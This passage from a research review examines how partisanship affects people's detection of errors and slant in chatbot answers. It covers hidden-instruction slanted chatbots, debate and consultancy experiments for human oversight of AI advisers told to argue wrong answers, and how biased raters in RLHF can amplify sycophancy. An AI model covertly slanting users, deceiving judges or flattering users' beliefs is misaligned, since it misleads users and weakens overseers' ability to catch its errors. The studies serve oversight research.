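If opposing politics had reduced the influence of He and colleagues' chatbots by 28%, as the stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's, the average rise in trust after a correct "True" would have fallen from 0.93 to about 0.67. Their estimates imply a drop that large only when both the chatbot and the headline are far from the user's politics. That case is also the closest to DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a supposedly opposing chatbot always contradicted something the participant believed. Both results may therefore mean that people discount an opposing source mainly when they dislike its message.

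This can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues found no such discount for false headlines, even though an opposing chatbot that debunks a falsehood the user likes is also delivering unwelcome news. The form of the conversation may also matter. In He and colleagues' study, participants asked the questions themselves, and many probably had no firm opinion about the headlines they were checking. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had just stated a belief, and ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it.

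The signals of political bias also differed in strength. He and colleagues let people infer each chatbot's politics from its sources and tone, and not everyone saw the intended difference. In randomly chosen pairs of ratings, the incongruent chatbot was rated further from the user's politics only 29 percentage points more often than it was rated closer. Both chatbots cited fact-checking organisations where they could, which may have reassured users who disliked the other sources. DiGiuseppe and Robison stated the bias outright, and even their shorter warning, without the photograph or the donations, had a substantial effect.

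Outside the laboratory, users may take a chatbot's name as a warning of political bias. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no public reputation, so its results may understate how much politics matters for a well-known system with a partisan image.

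A user who asks only their preferred chatbot may also never learn that another gives a different answer. Renault and colleagues found that, for posts on X that both Grok and Perplexity had checked, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. At least one verdict was wrong each time, and a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would have received opposite answers.

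## Whether people notice a political slant in a chatbot

The fact-checking chatbots' verdicts were either right or wrong, so people who accepted a wrong one had missed an error. But an answer can be slanted even when every claim in it is true, so looking up the claims gives little protection against slant. Users have to notice the slant themselves, and they may be slower to do so when it suits their politics.

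### Two tasks with a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Hidden instructions told one version to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", another as a "radical right US Republican" and the third as a neutral citizen. They also told the two slanted versions to avoid words such as "liberal" and "Republican". Participants knew they would be using an AI language model, but not that it might have a slant.

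In one task, participants learned about two obscure policies. One was a policy that liberals usually support, such as zoning for apartment buildings, and the other was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a marriage licence that makes divorce harder. Participants gave their opinion, questioned the chatbot and gave their opinion again. Most treated the chatbot like a search engine, and about 80% began by asking what the policy was.

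On the conservative policies, the liberal chatbot lowered support in both parties compared with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot raised support among Democrats but not significantly among Republicans, who may already have supported them too strongly to move much further. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot lowered support in both parties by similar amounts. The liberal chatbot had no significant effect, probably because even the neutral one raised support.

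In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0) and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points. All three changes differed significantly from those of people in the same party who used the neutral chatbot.

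One of the published conversations shows how this could happen without an obvious error. A Republican using the conservative chatbot to learn about apartment zoning decided early on to support it, because it would give people who couldn't afford a house somewhere to live. The chatbot replied that opponents worry about crowding, traffic and property values. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't considered, and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. Opponents of such zoning do raise these objections, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct.

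The chatbots' style offered few clues to their slant either. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, and found no significant difference in technique between the three versions. The versions differed in what they emphasised. For example, the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Someone who sees only one of these conversations may not realise what is missing.

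### Who noticed

After both tasks, participants said whether the AI models seemed "biased in any way". Among those who had used a slanted version, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Nearly half therefore missed the slant that the researchers had added.

Some people will call any chatbot biased, so the 54% should be compared with the rate for the neutral version. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that 17 of the 111 people who used that version, or 15%, said it was biased. Treating those answers as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.5, which means that people could tell slanted chatbots from the neutral one to some extent but tended to assume that a chatbot was fair. Some of the 17 may have been right, though, because the neutral version moved both parties to the left on the liberal policies.

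The matching figures for Democrats and Republicans don't show that people notice a slant they agree with as often as one they disagree with. About half of the participants in each party used a chatbot that leaned toward their own politics. If 34% of them noticed the slant, compared with 74% of those whose chatbot leaned the other way, the total for each party would still be 54%. Fisher and colleagues report detection rates by party, but not by whether the slant matched the participant's politics. Even if they did, each group would have only about 94 people, so the gap would have to be around 20 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

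The question also didn't specify the direction or kind of bias, so people counted as having noticed the slant even if they mistook the liberal version for a conservative one or had another kind of bias in mind, such as racial bias.

The sample conversations suggest that politics mattered. People whose chatbot shared their politics generally seemed comfortable agreeing with it, while some with an opposing chatbot argued. But those who argued did not always hold their position. One Democrat objected that schools were already underfunded, asked the conservative chatbot whether it was sure, and then moved ten points of the budget from education to veterans.

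*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared how well people detect biased wording when they agree or disagree with a statement's politics, though it used short news-like statements instead of a chatbot. The 214 participants first read statements, most of them with a visual aid such as a gauge of how biased the wording was. They then read new statements without the aid and marked the words they considered biased. Political agreement with the statement was the strongest predictor of poorer detection, and it lowered d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished biased words from unbiased ones.

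This differs from the headline experiments, where agreement made people more willing to accept a claim but hardly changed d′. The tasks may explain the difference. To mark a word as biased, readers have to recognize it as partisan, and their own side's vocabulary may sound neutral to them. An American who always calls the estate tax the "death tax" might not notice that the phrase is loaded. Practice can help, since participants who had seen biased phrases highlighted in the first part were better at finding them unaided in the second.

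### Whether noticing a slant protects people

Fisher and colleagues concluded that people who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't. When they added whether people noticed the slant to their statistical models, it had no significant effect on opinions or budgets. They warn that the study may have been too small to find an effect.

A more basic problem is that the models use a single detection term for every version of the chatbot. Suppose the conservative chatbot moves people six points to the right if they don't notice the slant but only two if they do, and the liberal chatbot moves people the same distances to the left. Noticing then removes two-thirds of the influence. But compared with people who don't notice, those who do end up four points further left with the conservative chatbot and four points further right with the liberal one. These differences average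 to zero, so the models could fail to show even a strong protective effect.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that knowing more about AI reduced the influence. The clearest evidence is that Democrats who said they knew more than most people became less favourable to the conservative policies. But this estimate also combines all the versions, including the liberal one, which pushed Democrats in that direction anyway.

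Separating the chatbots would still not show how noticing a slant affects people, because they answered the question after the conversation had affected them. Someone the chatbot had persuaded might judge it fair because they now agreed with it, which would make noticing look more protective than it is. Someone else might realise that the chatbot was slanted only after seeing how much their budget had changed, which would make noticing look less protective than it is. The conversations also depended on what people typed, and those who pressed the chatbot for its opinion may have seen both a more obvious slant and more persuasive arguments for it.

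The people who noticed may also have differed from the start. Republicans who judged correctly whether their chatbot was biased were on average five years younger than those who judged wrongly. A fair test of the effect of noticing would have to make a randomly chosen group notice the bias and leave the rest alone.

In the closest experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT less persuasive by warning people about its politics beforehand. This suggests that suspicion can protect people, contrary to what Fisher and colleagues concluded. However, people who have been warned know what to expect, and a warning can make them suspicious even of a chatbot with no slant. ChatGPT also argued openly for a conclusion in that experiment, whereas many of Fisher and colleagues' participants thought they were just looking something up.

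No one appears to have published a repeat of Fisher and colleagues' experiment with a newer model. DiGiuseppe and Robison used GPT-4.1, but they tested warnings rather than whether people notice a slant unaided. Many users also failed to see the intended difference between the two GPT-5.1 fact-checkers that He and colleagues built, so a newer model does not necessarily make a slant easier to spot.

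### How Democrats and Republicans rate the same answers

Fisher and colleagues created their slants artificially, while Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied whether Americans see a slant in the answers chatbots normally give. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political issues. They saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that raters said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

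Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant more than might be expected. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Some of these perceived slants must have been very small, because the average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

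A later round covered five major models available by late summer 2025. Hall's Free Systems article *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in every model, while Democrats saw one in three of the five. Raters placed Grok furthest to the left, even though Elon Musk, whose company makes it, has promised to make it politically neutral. The raters didn't know which answers were Grok's, so they could not have relied on its reputation.

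As in the apartment-zoning conversation, an answer could seem slanted without containing an error. One of Alibaba's models wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because this would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning.

The parties' average ratings can agree that an answer is slanted even when most individuals notice no slant. If 30% of raters call an answer left-leaning, 10% call it right-leaning and 60% see no slant, the average is to the left. These raters also knew they were looking for bias and saw two answers side by side, which makes omissions easier to spot. Ordinary users usually see one answer and are using the chatbot for some other purpose.

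There is also no objective measure of slant to check people's ratings against. When Republicans rate an answer as further left than Democrats do, Democrats may be overlooking a slant that suits them, or Republicans may be exaggerating one that doesn't. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. But instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw, particularly among Republicans, so Republicans' ratings must have depended at least partly on what the answers contained.

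### The hostile media effect

Opposing sides can each see the same report as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its side, counted more negative than positive references to that side, and expected neutral viewers to turn against that side. Students who knew more about the events saw more bias.

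Republicans saw a left-wing slant in chatbots, and Democrats mostly did too. If the hostile media effect dominated people's ratings, Democrats would have seen a right-wing slant. The results fit a weaker version, the *relative* hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on the direction of a slant but the side it works against sees more of it.

Both versions of the hostile media effect can arise because people disagree about where the middle is. Suppose answers range from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), and Democrats see −1 as neutral while Republicans see +1 as neutral. An answer at −2 looks left-leaning to both, by one point to Democrats and three to Republicans. An answer at 0 looks slightly right-wing to Democrats and slightly left-wing to Republicans, which is the original hostile media effect. An answer at −1 looks fair to Democrats and clearly slanted to Republicans.

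The original effect should therefore appear mainly with balanced answers, and most of the models' answers may have been too far left to produce it. Google's models are a better test because their average rating was close to neutral. That average could mean that neither party saw much slant, or that Democrats saw a slight lean to the right and Republicans a slight lean to the left. Free Systems reports that a gap between the parties remained even for Google's Gemini, but that gap could be the relative effect again. To confirm the original effect, Democrats would have to rate Gemini's answers as right-leaning.

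People may also judge a chatbot differently from a news outlet. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt showed the same text to people on both sides of the debate over genetically modified food, either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay. Readers saw the newspaper article as hostile to their side, but not the essay. Gunther and Schmitt suggested that people look for hostility when they think a text will influence a large audience. A private conversation with a chatbot may seem more like the essay, so users may be less alert to a slant than newspaper readers are.

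Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who received no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, even after talking to it about economic policy. That could change as chatbots become part of party politics. If politicians persuade more people that a particular chatbot favors the other side, those people will probably report more slant in its answers, even if the answers haven't changed.

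## Judges with strong beliefs who must catch a wrong AI adviser

It is hard to measure how often people miss slant in an AI's answers because there is no answer key to check against. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems use a more direct test. They choose questions with known answers, have an AI argue for the wrong answer some of the time, and count how often people reject that answer. One of these experiments recruited people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. It didn't sort the results by party, but it comes closest to measuring whether people miss more of an AI's errors when its answer matches their beliefs.

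### One adviser or two

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a design called *debate*, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single AI adviser. The adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and tries equally hard to persuade either way. A judge who always trusted it would be right only half the time.

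In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. An adviser's persistence also seems to mislead judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, on code, logic and maths problems, AI judges wrongly agreed much more often after a full consultancy than after a debate or an adviser's opening statement alone.

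Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both designs on people who already had firm views. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68. Half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective, and the other half held mainstream scientific views.

Each judge read a claim, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19, and said whether it was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which acted either as a single adviser or as both sides of a debate, and answered again. The AI could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and it was instructed to put winning ahead of honesty. The judges had only its arguments to rely on. There were 448 sessions with a single adviser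 and 448 with a debate, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time. After hearing a single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time.

### When the adviser backs the judge's first answer

Rahman and colleagues also divided the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right and whether it argued for the judge's first answer. The first two rows of this table show how often judges ended up rejecting the adviser's answer. The d′ and c in the last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to those rates and are not figures from the paper.

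| | Adviser backed the first answer | Adviser opposed the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong adviser rejected (hits) | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| Correct adviser rejected (false alarms) | 10.4% | 25.3% |
| d′ | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| c | 1.07 | 0.34 |

Judges missed 81% of the adviser's errors when it agreed with them and 51% when it disagreed. This 30-point gap overstates the effect of agreement. Each claim was either true or false, so judges who agreed with a wrong adviser had started with the wrong answer and could catch the error only by changing their minds. Judges who disagreed with a wrong adviser had started with the right answer and only had to keep it. They probably also knew more about the claim.

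Suppose two people are asked whether the federal deficit grew in 2026. One correctly says yes and the other says no. An adviser then argues to both that it didn't grow. The person who said no hears nothing to make them reconsider, while the person who said yes has an answer to defend and perhaps remembers a news report that supports it.

Part of the gap also comes from judges being more willing to reject any adviser who disagreed with them. They rejected correct advisers more than twice as often when those advisers opposed their first answer.

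The difference in d′ between the two columns is 0.27, with a standard error of roughly 0.3. It could easily be due to chance, especially since each judge made between six and seven judgments on average, and repeated judgments by one person carry less information than the same number from different people. The difference in c is much clearer, at 0.73 with a standard error of about 0.14. Even if the repeated judgments doubled that standard error, the difference would still be 2.6 times the doubled value.

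Agreement made judges more willing to accept the adviser's answers but did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. Studies of headlines show the same pattern. The shift here is slightly larger than the 0.66 that Hubeny and colleagues found for partisan headlines. That may be because advice that agrees with an answer a judge has just given matches the judge's view more closely than a headline that generally leans the same way.

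However, a shift in c doesn't show that judges examined opposing advisers more carefully. A judge who ignored the adviser and never changed their answer would reject every opposing adviser and no agreeing one, which would produce the largest possible shift without any scrutiny. The percentages imply that the real judges gave up their first answer about six times in ten when the adviser opposed it, and half the time when that answer was right. But some attachment to their first answers could still account for part of the shift.

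Ordinary reasoning could also explain this result. If people's first answers are right more often than not, an adviser who agrees with them is more likely to be right than one who disagrees. The judges' first answers were slightly better than chance. If the advisers were right in exactly half of the sessions, the figures in the table and the final accuracy of 60.0% imply that about 58% of first answers were correct.

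The single adviser can do harm even though it raised accuracy from 58% to 60%, because that gain is an average of two large, opposite effects. On the same assumption, judges were right about 83% of the time when the adviser was correct and about 37% of the time when it was wrong.

All of this concerns agreement with people's prior beliefs, not with their political party. One of the claims, for example, was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. A sceptic whose adviser agreed with them about that claim counts the same as a sceptic whose adviser agreed that hydroxychloroquine works.

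Attitudes to COVID-19 partly follow party lines in the United States, so a political version of the experiment would probably find a shift in the same direction. The shift could be larger if people are more reluctant to accept correction on claims that matter to their side. Researchers could test this by looking only at judges who began with the wrong answer and whose adviser gave the same wrong answer. If these judges caught fewer errors on congruent claims than on neutral ones of similar difficulty, a difference in their initial answers could not be the reason.

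### Whether debate helps both camps

In a debate, one of the two AIs always opposes the judge's first answer, so no judge hears only agreement. The debaters also attacked each other's evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion techniques in the sessions, and found that debaters cited conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. Wrong single advisers cited it only slightly less often than correct ones, so a judge could not have learned much from an adviser's style of argument about whether it was right.

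Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The published odds ratios make it possible to estimate the accuracy behind these differences:

| Final accuracy (approximate) | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 64% | 69% |

Sceptics gained less from debate partly because they had done better with a single adviser. The difference between sceptics and mainstream judges was not statistically significant for either design, so this doesn't show that mainstream judges are more gullible. The difference in how much debate helped the two groups was not significant either (odds ratio 1.55, interval 0.87 to 2.74, where 1 means debate helped both equally).

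The overall advantage of debate is also less certain than it looks. All 68 judges used the single adviser first, and the researchers then invited back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well for the debates. These judges may make better use of arguments in any format, and by then they had also had practice.

The judges' first answers suggest that those who returned knew no more beforehand than the others. Rahman and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Before hearing any arguments, the judges scored 0.266 in the single-adviser sessions and 0.272 in the debates.

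The arguments then changed the judges' confidence in opposite directions. Debate improved the score to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it to 0.335. Judges who talked to one adviser would have scored better by saying they were 50% sure every time. This overconfidence matters outside the laboratory because people who feel sure of an answer are unlikely to look it up.

The final version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS, includes human judgments of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage was 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. It was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was apparently much smaller on climate.

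The researchers also had GPT-4o act as a judge in the role of each human participant, using that person's background and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew these details too, the simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the people they were imitating. But after a debate, simulated and real judges reached the same verdict on the same claims only about 66% of the time. Given their accuracy, they would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Simulated partisans would therefore be a weak substitute for real ones in an experiment on political agreement.

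Debate can also backfire when neither side is right. Elasky and Nakasako had AI systems propose solutions to problems and defend them to an AI judge. In one test, when both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% under consultancy. They suggest that a judge who watches two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one must be right.

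Two AIs arguing opposite sides of a true-or-false claim, like those Rahman and colleagues used, can't both be wrong, but they could easily both be wrong about a number. If one AI argues that the deficit was $1.77 trillion and the other that it was $2.21 trillion, both are wrong, and a partisan judge may choose the figure they prefer.

### Checking an AI's answer online

Unlike the COVID-19 judges, who could not check what the AI told them, participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had plenty of time to do so. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers beforehand.

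For each question, participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimate. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, correct. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

On average, the research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so they could somewhat tell wrong answers from right ones. But they ended up with 73% to 74% of answers correct, less than the 75% they would have had by accepting every answer the AI gave.

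Participants' explanations suggest why. Many treated the lack of any contradiction as support for the AI. One, on a difficult legal question, "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes, in this case that the AI was probably right.

A sensible researcher would also become more confident after finding no contradiction, at least in a single case. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search finds a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. If the search finds no contradiction, the chance that the answer is correct rises from 75% to 83%. If it finds one, the chance falls to 27%. Across all the wrong answers, the researcher's average confidence falls to about 60%.

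Whatever the exact numbers, people who weigh evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in false answers as they learn more, but these participants became more confident. Either they gave too much weight to what they found, or the sources on these questions were unusually misleading. With only 12 wrong answers, a few misleading topics could have changed the result considerably.

Recchia and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to give half of the participants six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its own answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, and in the first wave of the experiment the participants who had them did slightly worse. Specialists reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% of these questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

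The second remedy was to pay participants for accuracy. The 39 participants in the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose after research. The researchers also changed some of the instructions at the same time, so comparing the waves does not isolate the effect of payment.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 participants who saw an AI answer, but their scores varied far more. Two outscored all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of them. This suggests that seeing the same answer pulls people towards the same level of performance, roughly the AI's, but the group is too small to show that AI advice holds good researchers back.

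These results show that having time to search is not enough to catch the AI's errors. None of the questions was political, so the results don't show that partisans check welcome answers less carefully. The button in the earlier fact-checking experiment revealed the answer, but real research turns up pages that each support or contradict part of a claim, and the reader must decide when to stop. A person who welcomes the answer and assumes that the AI is usually right has two reasons to stop at the first page that seems to agree.

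The conference version of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzes a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone, which seemed to show that people could catch the chatbot's mistakes. But on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't.

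That strategy combines the person's knowledge with the AI's without requiring anyone to examine the AI's reasoning. It works badly when people are sure of things that aren't true. A Republican who is certain that the deficit has stopped growing would keep that answer whatever the chatbot said, so they would miss the error if the chatbot made it too. The strategy by itself would make people worse at catching errors that match their confident beliefs.

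### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues also tested a simple version of debate on 192 people. Each person answered four questions on the same topics after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers.

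Overall, reading the arguments made no reliable difference to accuracy. People who read them were 73% accurate, and those who did not were 69% accurate. The model's own guesses were 75% accurate. But when the model's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more likely to reach the correct answer (p < 0.001). These questions were a quarter of the total, so if all of the four-point difference came from them, the gap on them would have been about 16 points.

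The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it doesn't show that the arguments made anyone a better judge. People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's guess overall, and they did not discount wrong guesses significantly more than correct ones. The arguments may therefore have made people defer less to the AI, much as the warnings about ChatGPT's politics did. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions where the model was right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues did find one when they gave AI judges a similar choice between one adviser and a debate.

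Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's guess had been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, they needed little skill because the model argued for the correct answer once the conversation began. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the truth from several replies, or did both.

Those 40 cases are the clearest examples of people catching an AI's errors by questioning it. But questioning would reveal no contradictions if the AI's account were mistaken but consistent. People also have to ask more than one question, and those who agreed with the first reply may see no reason to ask another.

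## What the asymmetry does to ratings used to train AI

A user who misses an error in a chatbot's answer is the only person misinformed, but when a rater misses one, the mistake can enter the training data and affect the answers other people get. If raters miss more of the errors that suit their politics, the finished system may make more errors of that kind.

### How ratings become a reward model

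Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides this method into three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers use these preference ratings to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

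The reward model learns from the raters' choices and has no answer key. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time. Fitting the model means working out the scores from the raters' choices. If raters choose A with probability p, the gap rA − rB is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, if they choose A 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

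When answer A is correct and answer B is false, the gap between their scores is the penalty for the error. Most pairs of answers get too few ratings to estimate this gap from those ratings alone, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. If raters are regularly lenient towards one kind of error, the model will learn a smaller penalty for it.

### A worked example with a lopsided pool

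As an invented example, suppose raters compare a correct answer about the 2026 deficit with one that gives a false figure. They prefer the correct answer 80% of the time when the error conflicts with their politics, but only 55% of the time when the error fits their politics. Suppose also that 70% of the raters are Democrats and 30% are Republicans. Online pools can easily lean this way. Stray and colleagues noticed too many liberals in their pilot studies, so they raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 in the main study to attract enough conservatives.

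A figure that is too high makes the Republican administration look worse, so it is congruent for the Democrats. The pool then prefers the correct answer 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 80% = 62.5% of the time, which gives a penalty of 0.51. If the figure is too low, the pool prefers the correct answer 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 55% = 72.5% of the time, and the penalty is 0.97. The penalty for an error that favors the majority's side is therefore about half the penalty for an equally large error that favors the minority's.

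With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the pool prefers the correct answer 67.5% of the time in both cases, and the penalty is 0.73. This is fair to the two parties, but the penalty is only about half of the 1.39 it would be if raters judged every error as strictly as they judge incongruent ones. It is smaller because half of the raters are still lenient towards any given error.

Hiring more raters of the same kind would not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that averaging removes raters' mistakes when the mistakes are independent and scattered around the right answer, but not when they persistently lean one way. They write about raters who work under stress, but their reasoning also applies to raters who share the same politics.

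The effect on the finished system depends on how strongly developers train it towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised last stage of training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β means stronger training towards high scores. This stage therefore multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(−β × penalty). The table applies this to a model that gave the false answer half the time before training.

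| | Penalty | False answers after training, β = 1 | False answers after training, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error flatters Democrats, 70% Democratic pool | 0.51 | 37.5% | 11.5% |
| Error flatters Republicans, 70% Democratic pool | 0.97 | 27.5% | 2.0% |
| Either error, balanced pool | 0.73 | 32.5% | 5.1% |
| Either error, raters as strict as with incongruent errors | 1.39 | 20.0% | 0.4% |

Optimizing harder for the ratings (a higher β) removes more errors of both kinds, but the remaining errors are more one-sided. With the lopsided pool, errors that favor Democrats are 1.4 times as common as errors that favor Republicans when β is 1, and nearly six times as common when β is 4.

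Training reduces errors in every row because the raters choose the correct answer more than half the time. If Democrats chose the correct answer only 30% of the time when the error suited their politics, the lopsided pool would choose it 45% of the time. Training would then slightly reward the error instead of penalizing it, which would make the error more common.

### How realistic the example is

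The headline experiments give a rough idea of what the real percentages might be. Suppose that a rater picks whichever answer raises less doubt, and that the correct answer suits one side and the false answer the other. In the signal detection model, the chance of picking the correct answer is then

Φ[(d′ ± s)/√2]

where s is the difference between the rater's thresholds for congruent and incongruent claims, and Φ is the reverse of the function z, so it turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The sign is minus when the error is congruent and plus when it is incongruent. The √2 is there because the doubt varies for both answers.

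The pooled American experiments had a d′ of 1.19 and a shift of 0.29, which means raters would prefer the correct answer 85% of the time when the error is incongruent and 74% when it is congruent. Hubeny and colleagues' headlines were harder and more partisan, with a d′ of 0.52 and a shift of 0.66, and the same percentages would be 80% and 46%. The invented 80% and 55% lie between these cases. In the lopsided pool, the pooled values would give a penalty of 1.22 for errors that flatter the majority and 1.50 for errors that flatter the minority. Hubeny and colleagues' values would give 0.25 and 0.83. The asymmetry would therefore matter most for claims that are both partisan and hard to judge.

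Raters who compare answers may catch more errors than people who judge single headlines. Two answers with different figures for the same deficit can't both be right, and noticing the conflict might prompt a rater to look the figure up. But raters also care about clarity, length and tone, so they could miss a wrong number in an otherwise better answer.

### Whether raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for signs of this in real ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy here means an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset released by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was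 consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The errors a reward model encourages depend on whether it favours agreement with the user or with most raters. If it favours agreement with the user, it will encourage errors that suit Democrats in conversations with Democrats, and errors that suit Republicans in conversations with Republicans. If it favours what most raters believe, it will encourage the same errors in everyone's answers, as in the worked example.

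Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a user's false belief because they find the supportive answer kinder, even if they know the belief is false, or because they share the belief. The researchers call the second reason "self-agreement", and political leniency would be an example of it. They conjecture that self-agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would weaken it. But separate raters have politics too, so using them might reduce the errors that suit each user's politics and leave the ones that suit the politics of most raters.

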